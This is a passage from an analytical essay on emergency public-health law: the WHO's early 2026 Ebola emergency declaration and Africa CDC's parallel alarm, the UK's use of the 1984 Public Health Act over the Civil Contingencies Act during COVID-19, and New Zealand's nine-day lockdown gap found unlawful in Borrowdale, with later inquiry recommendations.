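The better view is that the Director-General had been able to declare an emergency before receiving the committee's advice since the Regulations took effect in 2007, and that successive Directors-General had chosen to wait for their experts. The text gives some support to the opposite view. Article 12(2) calls the Director-General's initial view a "preliminary determination", and Article 12(4) lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding whether an emergency exists. Read strictly, these provisions mean that no declaration is complete until the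 committee has advised. But that reading makes it hard to explain why Article 12 requires the question of whether there is an emergency to go to the committee only when the Director-General and the state disagree.

The power is also limited because it depends on the affected government's agreement. Congo and Uganda agreed, and Tedros thanked them for their frankness. If China had objected in January 2020, the question would have gone to a committee that was split.

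Declaring first in May 2026 gained about two days. That is useful against a fast-moving disease, but the virus had already been circulating undetected for some time.

### Africa's separate alarm

Some African governments had already concluded that they should not have to wait for the WHO to act. The African Union set up the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in 2016, after the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa. In 2022 the agency became autonomous and gained the power to declare a public health emergency of continental security. It first used this power on 13 August 2024, for mpox, and the WHO declared a PHEIC for the same disease the next day.

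The agency's statute does not define such an emergency or set criteria for one. It requires only close consultation with the affected member states and, where appropriate, others with a stake. For mpox, a group of twenty advisers developed its own definition and criteria in nine areas, including severity, transmission and the effect on health systems, but a future group could choose different ones.

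Supporters argue that a continental body knows local conditions better and has less reason to wait until a disease threatens rich countries. The WHO's West African declaration had come only after Ebola spread further afield, which many Africans took as proof that their lives counted for less. A regional declaration can also put pressure on the WHO. It may have done so in 2024, when the WHO's declaration followed a day later, but a day is hardly long enough to assemble an expert committee, so the WHO was probably already preparing its decision.

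The main argument against two alarms is that they can duplicate work and confuse governments about which advice to follow. Experts who reviewed the proposed amendments to the Regulations saw this risk in plans for regional alerts, since the WHO had already used PHEICs for outbreaks confined largely to one region. A second declaration can also further reduce an affected country's trade and travel. In 2024 the WHO and Africa CDC limited the confusion by agreeing on a single plan and budget within weeks. But neither had enough money to guarantee vaccines, tests and staff, and a second alarm did not provide it. Having two alarms is useful in case one body hesitates, provided that Africa CDC writes down its criteria before the next outbreak.

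### Entry bans and a quarantine site

The WHO's declaration said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then use unmonitored crossings. The formal recommendations of 22 May, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), were more cautious, saying that the WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time". They recommended that affected countries screen departing travellers and stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad.

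Within days of the declaration, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, as Khabook recounts, although the WHO had listed no cases in South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days and linked the decision to the football World Cup. The American government also arranged to build a quarantine site for its citizens on a Kenyan military base, with American staff and no role for Kenya's health authorities. Kenya's High Court suspended the plan.

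Khabook argues that blanket bans fit badly with Article 43's proportionality requirement. A government could answer that a disease with no vaccine and a high death rate justifies restrictions that give it time to prepare. That argument supports some restriction, but nationality is a poor guide to who has been exposed. An American returning from Ituri might be a threat, unlike a Congolese citizen who has lived abroad for years. Screening and monitoring travellers who had been in the affected areas would have matched the risk more closely.

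Both countries had rejected the 2024 amendments, but this made little difference because the limits in Article 43 date from 2005. How the Regulations apply to the Kenyan site is less clear. Article 43 covers what states do at or within their own borders, and Khabook finds no clear rule for a state that sets up health facilities in another country. A national court provided the effective check in this case.

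### What the epidemic did next

Uganda controlled its outbreak. It postponed its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people, and by late August it had had no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The epidemic in Congo kept growing. The August figures come from *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which WHO updated through the year. The figures for 24 November come from Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

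| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 (and 246 suspected) | 80 suspected |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 24 November | over 12,000 | over 5,900 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

Confirmed cases doubled in the twelve weeks after 26 August. Kenya and Nigeria also reported cases, but neither had new ones in the first half of November. On 18 November Tedros, following the committee's advice, determined that the epidemic was still a PHEIC. A week later he issued updated recommendations calling for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and better protection against infection in health facilities.

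### Law, insecurity and money

The declaration came early and the epidemic still became a disaster, so the timing of the declaration cannot have been the main problem. WHO's November bulletin (2026) identified rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people in the two months before the declaration. In the autumn, health workers were following up between 79 and 84 percent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent. WHO's December update, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reports the worst results in North Kivu, another province affected by the conflict. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. Binding recommendations would not have made the roads safe or persuaded frightened families to bring sick relatives in for treatment.

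Uganda's experience fits this explanation. It faced the same virus, received the same alarm and had no vaccine either. The comparison is imperfect because Uganda started with two known patients, while Congo's epidemic had already spread through several districts.

Funding cuts did a different kind of damage, much of it before the declaration. Khabook reports that the United States cancelled about 80 percent of the global health awards made by USAID, its foreign aid agency, ending the work of thousands of community health workers who would have spotted unusual illness. American officials then learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed a border. The WHO, short of American money, cut programmes in both affected countries.

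The cuts very plausibly delayed detection, but nobody can say by how long. Conflict also makes disease harder to detect, and GeneXpert, a widely used automated testing system, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. A declaration also could not quickly fix the lack of a vaccine. It was November before expert groups recommended adding the first candidates designed for this virus to an existing trial in Congo, as WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) explains.

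The Regulations are more to blame for what went wrong after the alarm. They set no practical penalty for the entry bans and did not oblige any government to pay for the response. By 20 May Tedros had released 3.9 million dollars from the WHO's contingency fund. The European Union gave 15 million euros and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, and Germany pledged about 160 million euros in broader development aid to the two countries over two years. Field coordinators still reported shortfalls. Developing countries had asked for a new fund during the negotiations on the amendments. Instead they got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which helps states find money from existing sources and encourages donors to give more.

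## United Kingdom: the choice among three emergency statutes

When COVID-19 reached the United Kingdom, ministers could use either of two existing statutes or ask Parliament for a new one, which officials had partly drafted years earlier. Parliament passed the new one, the Coronavirus Act 2020, in three sitting days. But ministers used an older law on infectious disease, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to order people to stay at home. They never used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament had designed for national emergencies and which would have given MPs much more control.

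The choice of statute greatly reduced parliamentary scrutiny but contributed much less to the late start of the first lockdown, for which a public inquiry has since criticised the government.

### What each statute allowed

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act grants the widest powers. With a few exceptions, ministers may make any rule that an Act of Parliament could make, and may override any existing Act except the Human Rights Act 1998 and Part 2 itself. To use these powers, they must meet three tests, known as the "triple lock", and then face early and repeated votes in Parliament. The tests are emergency, necessity and urgency, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Some writers use the label for a slightly different set of three tests that includes geographical proportionality.

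Part 2A of the 1984 Act is as much an everyday law as an emergency one. Parliament added it in 2008, after SARS, to bring the law of England and Wales into line with the International Health Regulations. Health officials routinely use public health law against small outbreaks, and ministers can make regulations under Part 2A without declaring an emergency.

The Coronavirus Act grew out of a draft influenza pandemic bill, which officials prepared after a 2016 exercise tested the country's readiness. Most of its more than 340 pages are technical. The Act let retired doctors return to work, supported the furlough scheme that paid the wages of idle staff, and allowed officials to detain people who might be infectious. It also gave ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland powers that their own public health laws lacked. It contained no lockdown power specific to COVID-19, even though MPs were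 still debating it when the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced the first lockdown.

| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Public Health Act 1984, Part 2A | Coronavirus Act 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency exists or is imminent, existing law is inadequate, and the need is urgent | No emergency required; restrictions must be proportionate, and the most intrusive need a serious and imminent threat | In force once passed; ministers could switch provisions on and off |
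| Time limit | Regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can remake them | None in the Act; each set of regulations fixes its own | Two years for most provisions, which ministers could extend by six months at a time |
| Parliamentary control | Both Houses must approve regulations within 7 days and can amend them | Normally a vote beforehand; in urgent cases, a vote within 28 days; no power to amend | A Commons vote every six months and a ministerial report every two |
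| Territory | Whole of the UK | England and Wales | Whole of the UK |

### Regulations first, votes later

Most COVID-19 restrictions were regulations, a form of law that ministers write under powers in an Act. Serious restrictions under the 1984 Act normally follow the draft affirmative procedure, in which the minister can sign the regulations only after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft. Under the made affirmative procedure, the minister signs first and the regulations take effect immediately, but they lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. To use this faster route, a minister need only declare that they consider the matter urgent.

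Under the made affirmative procedure, members vote on rules that the public is already obeying and the police are already enforcing. They can still reject the rules, but that would end a restriction in the middle of an outbreak, so the vote is a much weaker check than one held before the rules take effect.

The first lockdown in England shows how long the wait could be.

- On 20 March 2020, COBR, the committee through which ministers and officials manage national crises, discussed tighter restrictions. The advice was to rely on the 1984 Act.
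- On 23 March, Johnson told the public on television to stay at home. MPs held their first debate on the Coronavirus Bill the same day.
- On 25 March, the bill became law and Parliament began a four-week recess.
- On 26 March, ministers brought in the lockdown regulations under the 1984 Act. Nobody could leave home without a "reasonable excuse", and anyone who did so committed an offence.
- On 4 May, the House of Commons debated those regulations.

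The instruction to stay at home had no legal force for three days, and MPs did not debate the law behind it for another 39. This did not break the 28-day rule, because days in a recess of more than four days do not count. The 2004 Act, by contrast, requires the recall of an absent Parliament, and regulations made under it on 26 March would have lapsed after seven days unless both Houses approved them.

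Emergency procedure was easy to justify in March 2020, but ministers went on using it for two years. Hallett counts 582 COVID-19 instruments that the government laid before Parliament up to 3 March 2022, 118 of them made affirmative. The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers (2024), a group of lawyers, academics and health experts led by the former judge Jack Beatson, gives figures for the 1984 Act alone from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Ministers used the made affirmative procedure for 100 sets of domestic health regulations under the Act. Parliament approved one set in advance, and four were made by a weaker procedure that requires no vote. The rules on international travel, including hotel quarantine, mostly needed no vote either.

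Some of these measures were not urgent. On 4 June 2020 the government announced that passengers on public transport would have to wear face coverings from 15 June. It had ten days to seek Parliament's approval, but instead laid the regulations before Parliament on 14 June under the urgent procedure. The Scottish government did much the same with vaccine certificates in 2021, announcing the policy in August and making the regulations at the end of September without a prior vote.

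The speed also affected enforcement. Ministers amended one set of travel regulations 57 times, and prosecutors charged some people under versions that no longer applied. Police leaders once received a new law 16 minutes before it took effect.

Jonathan Jones, who headed the government's legal department until September 2020, told the Independent Commission that officials were under immense pressure and that nobody had allowed time for scrutiny. That is a good explanation for the lack of scrutiny in March 2020, but a poor one when ministers had announced rules well in advance.

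### Why ministers left the 2004 Act unused

The government's main legal argument against using the 2004 Act was that it had foreseen the pandemic. On 26 February 2020 COBR accepted that ministers should use ordinary legislation for an emergency they can foresee. A briefing note for its meeting on 2 March doubted that the Act's urgency test would be met, because officials expected about eight weeks before the peak, long enough to pass a bill. A court might therefore strike down regulations made under the Act.

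Matt Hancock, then health secretary, later told the Inquiry that the Act could be legally binding only for "unforeseen" events. None of the Act's three tests contains that condition, and its official notes give an epidemic as an example of an emergency. Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, told the Independent Commission that his department had received firm legal advice against using the Act. The note to COBR was more tentative, and Hallett found that it offered no definitive legal assessment.

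Officials also had practical and political reasons not to use the 2004 Act. The note warned that it would bring "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny", and a briefing for Johnson said that using it would "signal lack of grip". Hancock objected that any lockdown would probably last longer than 30 days. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed government business in the Commons, preferred the Act, but the government did not use it.

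The government's strongest argument for a new bill was that Parliament could examine it before it took effect. But Parliament had three days to examine the bill and did not vote on the lockdown until long after it began, which removed much of the justification for introducing a new bill.

*Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) argued that the 2004 Act was the best law for the purpose and that the reasons for avoiding it "should not be tolerated". The Act covers events that threaten loss of life, illness or disruption to health services, and COVID-19 threatened all three. Parliament had also written it after long consultation instead of in a panic. The paper answered the complaint that 30 days was too short by saying that the limit exists to keep ministers continually accountable. Daniel Greenberg, who drafted the Act, told the Independent Commission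 that the government had been trying to avoid scrutiny. Bethell denied this, saying that ministers wanted to keep Parliament on their side.

There are better objections to the 2004 Act than the ones the government relied on. Seven days is a short time to examine complicated rules, and MPs who must renew dozens of them every month may approve them with little scrutiny. Health policy is also devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whereas the 2004 Act gives emergency powers to ministers in London, who must normally consult the devolved governments but don't need their consent. Johnson and Hancock thought a single set of rules would have worked better against a virus that crosses borders. Nicola Sturgeon and Mark Drakeford, then the first ministers of Scotland and Wales, thought local control allowed a better response to different patterns of infection.

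The devolution argument is strong for a pandemic lasting two years, but much weaker for the first month, when all four governments wanted nearly the same restrictions. Ministers could have used the 2004 Act for 30 days while Parliament scrutinised the Coronavirus Bill properly. By 23 March infections were rising fast, so the urgency would have been hard to dispute.

### The answer in Dolan

The 1984 Act carried its own legal risk, because the lockdown would be unlawful if Parliament had not meant the Act to confine millions of healthy people. Several lawyers doubted that it had. The Act's earlier uses included requiring doctors to report certain diseases and letting councils disinfect premises.

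In late 2020, the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* that ministers could use the Act to impose national restrictions, including lockdowns. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal. The government therefore already had this power when it needed it in March, but nobody could be sure of that at the time.

In upholding the lockdown, *Dolan* also made the 2004 Act, which has the stronger parliamentary controls, harder to use. The Act's necessity test bars ministers from making emergency regulations that they could make under another law, unless relying on that law would risk serious delay, it might not be effective enough, or ministers cannot find out in time whether it applies. Doubts about the 1984 Act might well have met the last exception in March 2020, but since *Dolan* they no longer can. The Independent Commission concluded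 that the necessity test will probably rule out the 2004 Act in most future health emergencies.

### Too little, too late

Hallett found that the four governments of the UK had not appreciated the scale of the threat and had done too little, too late. The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and the mandatory lockdown a week later. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that a lockdown had become unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one. Earlier voluntary steps might have made it unnecessary. The Inquiry's examples, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, were social distancing and the isolation of people with symptoms and their households.

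The Inquiry's summary also stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. This estimate drew most of the headlines.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objects that the word "established" overstated the certainty of a modelled result and that the summary misdescribed the scenario. Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London did the modelling, confirmed that in the scenario both the voluntary measures and the lockdown began a week earlier, with people keeping their distance from around 9 March and the lockdown following on 16 March. The 23,000 therefore includes lives that the earlier voluntary measures would have saved, and a lockdown on 16 March with nothing before it would presumably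 have saved fewer.

Connah (2026), replying for the Inquiry, accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report used more careful language. He wrote that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not just the model.

Other critics question the models themselves. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April 2020, which policymakers had not quite expected. People who died of COVID-19 typically did so about three weeks after infection, so a peak that early suggests new infections may have started to fall before the lockdown began. If so, voluntary changes in behaviour had already done much to reduce infections.

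Despite these criticisms, measures that cut contact a week sooner would almost certainly have prevented many deaths that spring, because infections were growing exponentially in early March. The criticisms mainly make the number of deaths prevented uncertain, and an estimate that stops on 1 July cannot show how many of those people would have survived the later waves.

### Law or decision-making

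Most of the evidence suggests that ministers' decisions caused the delay. They had made regulations under the 1984 Act as early as 10 February to allow the detention of travellers with symptoms, and declared an emergency under those regulations the same day. The lockdown regulations relied on the same Act and did not need the Coronavirus Act, at least in England and Wales. The voluntary measures of 16 March needed no legislation, so ministers could have announced them at any time.

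The more important mistake was COBR's assumption, on 18 February, that the country would not need new legislation before the end of March. Hallett accepted that this was consistent with some of the modelling available then. But officials had planned around the peak of the epidemic, even though restrictions do most good well before it. Bethell said the government made decisions very late and "often extremely reluctantly", even when the evidence was clear.

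For most of the critical period, ministers had not decided to use emergency powers, so they were not waiting for lawyers to find them one. The law still caused some difficulty. Ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland did not have the full range of powers until the Coronavirus Act, so a legally binding UK-wide lockdown on 16 March would have required either an earlier bill or the 2004 Act. The doubts about the 1984 Act also can't have made a cautious government more willing to act.

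Better emergency law would therefore not have prevented most of the delay, though it could have brought more scrutiny to the decision. A government that has to explain its plans to Parliament every few weeks is more likely to learn in time that its assumptions are wrong. But Parliament sat for most of February and March 2020, and ministers still acted late.

### Proposals for the next emergency

The Independent Commission recommended keeping the 1984 Act as the main law for health emergencies and limiting the use of its urgent "made affirmative" procedure. Its chief proposal was to require a formal declaration of an "urgent health situation" before ministers could use that procedure.

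1. The minister consults the chief medical officer, and must consider that a disease or contaminant may endanger health and that regulations are needed urgently.
2. Parliament approves the declaration in advance or, if that is impracticable, within 14 days. It also sees the medical officer's advice.
3. The declaration ends after two months unless Parliament votes to extend it.
4. While it lasts, ministers can still make regulations immediately, but Parliament votes within 14 days instead of 28, and the regulations expire after two months.
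5. If a recess would delay that vote beyond 21 days, Parliament returns, online if necessary.

Under the last of these rules, MPs would normally have voted on the first lockdown by 16 April 2020. Other restrictions would need approval in advance and would expire after six months. An emergency Act like the Coronavirus Act would last at most nine to twelve months, and ministers could not extend it by regulation. The Commission also wanted a parliamentary committee with an opposition chair to oversee the response, and a way for people to contest fixed penalties, which reached £10,000 during the pandemic.

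Scotland already has part of this system. Since 2022, its ministers have generally needed a public health declaration, which the Scottish Parliament must approve, before imposing domestic restrictions. They must also review most restrictions every 21 days. Lord Blencathra, who chaired a House of Lords committee on ministers' powers during the pandemic, thought such designs naive because a future government would claim that its emergency was different and write new rules. The Commission replied that most of the restrictions in 2020 relied on law that already existed. That is a fair answer, although Parliament can always replace a statute that ministers find inconvenient.

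Hallett adopted several of these ideas in November 2025. Recommendation 15 would make the draft affirmative procedure standard for substantial emergency powers under public health law. Ministers could depart from it only under clear criteria. If they did, their regulations would typically expire within two months, and they would have to report to the legislature every two months. Hallett also proposed, in Recommendation 16, a review of whether the 2004 Act could be used temporarily until Parliament passes a more specific law, including whether to adjust the triple lock and the time limits. She did not decide whether ministers should have used that Act in 2020.

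In its reply of 25 March 2026, the UK Government (2026) agreed that Parliament should oversee emergency law and called sunset clauses and reporting duties useful, but did not commit to either. The government of the day would choose the procedure after a "case-by-case" assessment. This leaves the decision with ministers, whose repeated claims of urgency had prompted the recommendation.

The government agreed to review the 2004 Act and will combine this with a review of the related planning regulations, already due before Parliament by March 2027. The previous review, in 2022, found the emergency powers fit for purpose as a last resort and recommended no changes to them. In its consultation, 77 percent of respondents opposed altering the triple lock. The new review may make the 2004 Act easier to use, but the government's reply promised no amendment to the 1984 Act. Under that Act, a minister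 in England can still impose a lockdown by declaring it urgent, and Parliament might not vote on it for 28 days, or longer if there is a recess.

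## New Zealand: a lockdown that began partly without legal basis

On 25 March 2020 New Zealand's government told everyone to stay at home for weeks, starting that night, and the police warned that they would arrest anyone who refused. For the first nine days no law required people to stay at home. A health official already had the power to impose the rule, as a court later confirmed, but he had not used it.

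### Three statutes and no explicit lockdown power

New Zealand had three laws ready, and none of them mentioned a national stay-at-home order.

Section 70 of the Health Act 1956 was the most useful provision. It lists what a medical officer of health may do to stop an infectious disease, and much of the list goes back to 1900. An officer can use these powers if there is a minister's authorisation, a state of emergency or an epidemic notice. The Director-General of Health, who runs the health ministry, can act as a medical officer of health anywhere in the country if he has the right medical qualifications. Ashley Bloomfield, the Director-General in 2020, had them.

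Two of the section's powers mattered for a lockdown. One let him close whole classes of premises and forbid people to gather in outdoor places of amusement or recreation, but it did not apply to private homes. The other let him require "persons" to be isolated or quarantined, but did not specify whether that could mean the entire population. Several neighbouring powers referred to a single health district, which suggested a smaller group. But there was a partial precedent from the polio epidemic of 1925, when officials used an earlier version of the section to close every school in the country and stop children travelling between the North and South Islands.

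The Epidemic Preparedness Act 2006 lets the Prime Minister issue an epidemic notice with the health minister's agreement. The notice makes the powers in section 70 available and allows the government to modify other statutes quickly by order, but it does not confine anyone.

Civil defence law was also poorly suited to enforcing a lockdown. During a state of emergency, police may direct people to stop an activity that could "cause or substantially contribute to an emergency", but may only request that people do something to limit the emergency. The judges who later examined these powers thought going outside was unlikely to count as such an activity.

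That left the isolation power as the only realistic basis for a lockdown. The power belonged to a health official, but Cabinet was always going to make a decision on this scale, and this mismatch caused most of the trouble that followed.

### What ministers announced and what the order said

Officials had expected to spend about two weeks at a lower alert level, which would have given them time to work out the details. Over the weekend of 21 and 22 March, new modelling and the first cases of community transmission persuaded them that they had no time left. On Monday 23 March the Prime Minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the country would enter the highest alert level in 48 hours.

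An alert was then sent to mobile phones, telling people that they must remain wherever they stayed that night. The police commissioner said people were better off on their own couch than on a cold bench in a cell. The government's website told people not to go hunting or hiking.

The order that Bloomfield signed on 25 March used only the power over premises and gatherings. He did not use the isolation power until 3 April. The High Court of New Zealand's *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020) sets out the differences in detail, and the main ones were these:

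| Activity | Announcements from 23 March | Order of 25 March | Order of 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a non-essential shop | Forbidden | Forbidden | Still forbidden |
| Leaving home without an essential reason | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Visiting a friend's house | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, except under shared-household arrangements |
| Meeting a friend in a park | Forbidden | Allowed at two metres, or closer for under 15 minutes | Forbidden; limited recreation only, at a distance from others |

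### Justified but unlawful

Andrew Borrowdale challenged the lockdown in court, and three High Court judges decided the case on 19 August 2020. He accepted that the restrictions were a necessary and proportionate response to the virus, and disputed only whether the law authorised them. Under the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990, a limit on a protected right has to be "prescribed by law" as well as reasonable.

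The government's lawyers first argued that the announcements were non-binding guidance. The judges disagreed, pointing to the constant use of "must" and the threats of enforcement. They said they too had understood the statements as law at the time.

The government then argued that an announcement limits nobody's rights until the police act on it. The court replied that, by this reasoning, a proclamation against going to church would limit nobody's rights until the police arrested a worshipper. People had stayed at home because they believed they had to, and that was enough to limit their freedom of movement, assembly and association.

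The fallback argument was that the announcements might have exercised the isolation power, since it does not have to be exercised in writing. But only a medical officer could exercise it, and Bloomfield had only urged people to stay at home. On 27 March he told reporters that he had used section 70 to prohibit large gatherings and close premises, but he did not mention isolation. The court held that an official must use a power backed by criminal penalties unequivocally and precisely, and cannot do so by implication or after the event.

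Police brought 25 charges under the health and civil defence laws during the nine days. The judges did not know whether any of the 15 Health Act charges concerned people who had broken the instruction to stay at home.

Borrowdale's other challenges failed. The judges held that the isolation power could cover the whole country, much as the English courts did with the Public Health Act in *Dolan*. They read section 70 broadly because it applies only in a health emergency and for a limited time. They said Parliament should pass specific legislation if a crisis continued.

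The court was also generous about the drafting. The first order let essential businesses open "as described" on a government website, where officials kept changing the list. In April 2020 a parliamentary committee warned that the order could lawfully refer only to the list as it stood on the day of signing. The court avoided the problem by treating the website as advisory, which let the order stand. But a shopkeeper deciding in March whether to open would surely have treated the list as binding.

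The court's remedy was a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position. The judges found even this "finely balanced", because the error had lasted nine days and a single order could have prevented it, but they decided that courts have a particular duty to watch over the rule of law in an emergency. The court's press summary, *Andrew Borrowdale v Director-General of Health and Attorney-General* (2020), described the outcome as "justified, but unlawful".

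### Scrutiny while Parliament was adjourned

On the day the lockdown began, the House of Representatives set up an opposition-led Epidemic Response Committee to do the questioning that normally happens in the chamber. *Parliamentary scrutiny of COVID-19 legislation*, a comparison published by the Parliament of Victoria in Australia, records that the committee met remotely three days a week to hear from ministers and senior officials. It held 24 meetings before the House disbanded it on 26 May.

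This was far more scrutiny than British ministers faced during their Parliament's four-week recess. But the committee could only ask questions. Section 70 does not require Parliament to vote on a medical officer's orders, so Bloomfield could confine the country until further notice without MPs' approval.

### A new Act in two days

Parliament changed this with the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020. The government introduced the bill on 12 May and Parliament passed it late the next day, hours before restrictions eased. The opposition parties National and ACT voted against it, according to the law firm Buddle Findlay's *The Government's COVID-19 response* (2020).

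The Act moved the main power from the health official to a minister.

- The minister made the orders, after considering the Director-General's advice and consulting the Prime Minister and the justice minister. The Director-General could still make them in specified circumstances.
- The government had to publish an order 48 hours before it took effect, unless the need to contain the virus was urgent.
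- An order lapsed automatically if the House did not confirm it, normally within ten sitting days.
- The Act itself lapsed unless the House voted to continue it, at intervals of 90 days or more.

These controls were better than those British MPs had over the 1984 Act, and they put responsibility on the people who were making the decisions. But days when the House is away do not count as sitting days, so a long recess could delay a vote considerably. In its *Submission on COVID-19 Public Health Response Act* (2020), the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties wanted the Attorney-General to report to MPs on whether each order was consistent with the Bill of Rights, so that they would know what they were approving. Norton and Knight, in a 2024 report for ICNL, a civil society law organisation, noted that ministers could make orders for "very broad purposes".

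Despite its renewal clause, the New Zealand Parliament's *COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020* (2020) remained in force until 26 November 2024, when its own section 3 repealed it. The Act expired as designed, four and a half years after Parliament had debated it for two days.

### The quarantine lottery

From 10 April 2020 to 28 February 2022, everyone arriving in New Zealand had to stay in a government quarantine facility, including citizens, who have a right under the Bill of Rights Act to enter the country. Rooms were scarce. Franks Ogilvie's *Case Brief* (2022), a law firm's summary of the litigation, explains that most people had to try for one through an online "virtual lobby", which the public soon called a lottery. People with special circumstances could use a separate emergency route.

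Grounded Kiwis, a group of New Zealanders stuck overseas, took the government to court and won in April 2022. Justice Mallon accepted that quarantine was a critical part of the strategy for eliminating the virus. But the virtual lobby for quarantine places did not consider anyone's personal circumstances, and the emergency criteria were too narrow to make up for that, as RNZ's *Grounded Kiwis wins High Court challenge over MIQ* (2022) reports. According to the headnote in New Zealand Law Reports' *Grounded Kiwis Group Inc v Minister of Health* (2022), officials had misinterpreted two of those criteria, and the system made no allowance for people who faced an unreasonable delay.

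The case differs from *Borrowdale*, in which the March 2020 policy was proportionate but lacked a legal basis. Here the quarantine policy was sound, but the government's system for allocating rooms restricted the right to return more than it could justify. *New Zealand's pandemic border fortress* (Knight and Norton, 2022) describes the judge's assessment of the whole regime as mixed.

The challenge focused on the last four months of 2021, when quarantine had been running for well over a year. The government could have designed a system by then that distinguished a traveller with a dying parent from one with flexible plans, so a crude way of allocating rooms was harder to excuse than in the first weeks of the emergency. Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2022) reports that the minister, Chris Hipkins, acknowledged the finding that the lobby may have infringed some citizens' rights between 1 September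 and 17 December 2021. The quarantine requirement had ended by the time the court ruled, so the judgment did not help anyone return sooner.

### Mandates and "Lesson Two"

The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned reported in two phases. The first report, in November 2024, found that some vaccine requirements had covered too many people and lasted too long, and that they had harmed individuals and families and weakened the country's social cohesion.

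The findings of the second phase, published on 10 March 2026, were broadly similar. According to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*, the inquiry found that the government should have introduced the mandate for border workers sooner and lifted it sooner, and that extending mandates to family carers went too far. The High Court had already found that extension unlawful. Te Ao Māori News' *Not justified High Court slams MIQ lottery* (2022) notes that a court had also ruled the mandates for police and defence staff an unjustified limit on rights, and that the government was appealing the decision.

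The second report treats mandates as a valid tool that governments should use "with great care". It particularly criticises how little anyone monitored their effects. Ardern told the Commission that ministers had assumed people who left their jobs might come back once a mandate ended, but many did not. By July 2024, almost 25 percent of education workers who had declined vaccination were out of work, compared with 11 percent of those vaccinated early. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap, but ministers could have seen part of it at the time if someone had been collecting the data.

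The Commission concluded that ministers had not received full advice about mandates for 12- to 17-year-olds, but the Ministry of Health has since said this is incorrect.

As its second lesson, NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned's *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) recommends a permanent statute for pandemics, calling legislation "the guardrail for fundamental rights and freedoms". The statute would set out the most intrusive powers, including restrictions on movement and vaccine requirements, and their limits. Decision-makers would have to consider human rights, proportionality, and the social and economic costs before using these powers. Parliament would pass the statute through the ordinary process, with public input, so that a future government would not need another special law passed under urgency.

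This goes further than the High Court did in 2020. The judges thought the Act of May 2020 showed the system working properly, with old powers covering the first weeks before Parliament took over. The Commission wanted Parliament to legislate before an emergency. *Whītiki Aotearoa* argues that such preparation is more likely to succeed in "settled, normal times", and McLean had reached much the same conclusion in 2022. The nine-day gap only partly supports them. With a clearer statute, ministers would have known who had to sign what, but Bloomfield already had the power he needed, and no statute can ensure that an official uses the right section.

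The New Zealand Government declined to write a separate pandemic law and instead promised, in *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (29 July 2026), to review the Health Act. A revised Health Act could achieve the same thing if it contained the same powers and limits. But the review may not lead to a bill, and section 70 has kept most of its century-old wording through several rounds of amendment. Alexander Gillespie, a law professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Govt responds to Covid inquiry* (2026), urged the political parties to agree on lockdowns, borders and mandates, especially where the law will have to change.

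Cabinet also agreed that in a future pandemic it would publish the advice behind any major decision affecting individual rights within five working days. This is close to the seven-day publication duty that McLean proposed. Such a rule would have let outsiders compare the advice with the order in March 2020 and spot the difference. For now the commitment is a Cabinet decision, which a later Cabinet can reverse.

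### Did public trust make the gap harmless?

The government's defenders have a good case that the missing order made no practical difference. New Zealanders largely complied, Borrowdale himself accepted that the measures were justified, and the same people would have stayed at home if Bloomfield had signed the order on 25 March. The government's lawyer called such errors "technical" and said the government would have found a way to impose the lockdown. After the judgment, Attorney-General David Parker stressed in a statement published by Scoop that all the formal health orders had been lawful.

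The opposing view is that a government that acts without legal authority once and faces no consequences will find it easier to do so again. The New Zealand Initiative's *Kiwis Should Be Concerned If Lockdown Broke The Law*, a think tank statement issued before the ruling, argued that democratic governments must obey the law even in emergencies. The Law Society told the court that the announcements had made lawful activities look unlawful.

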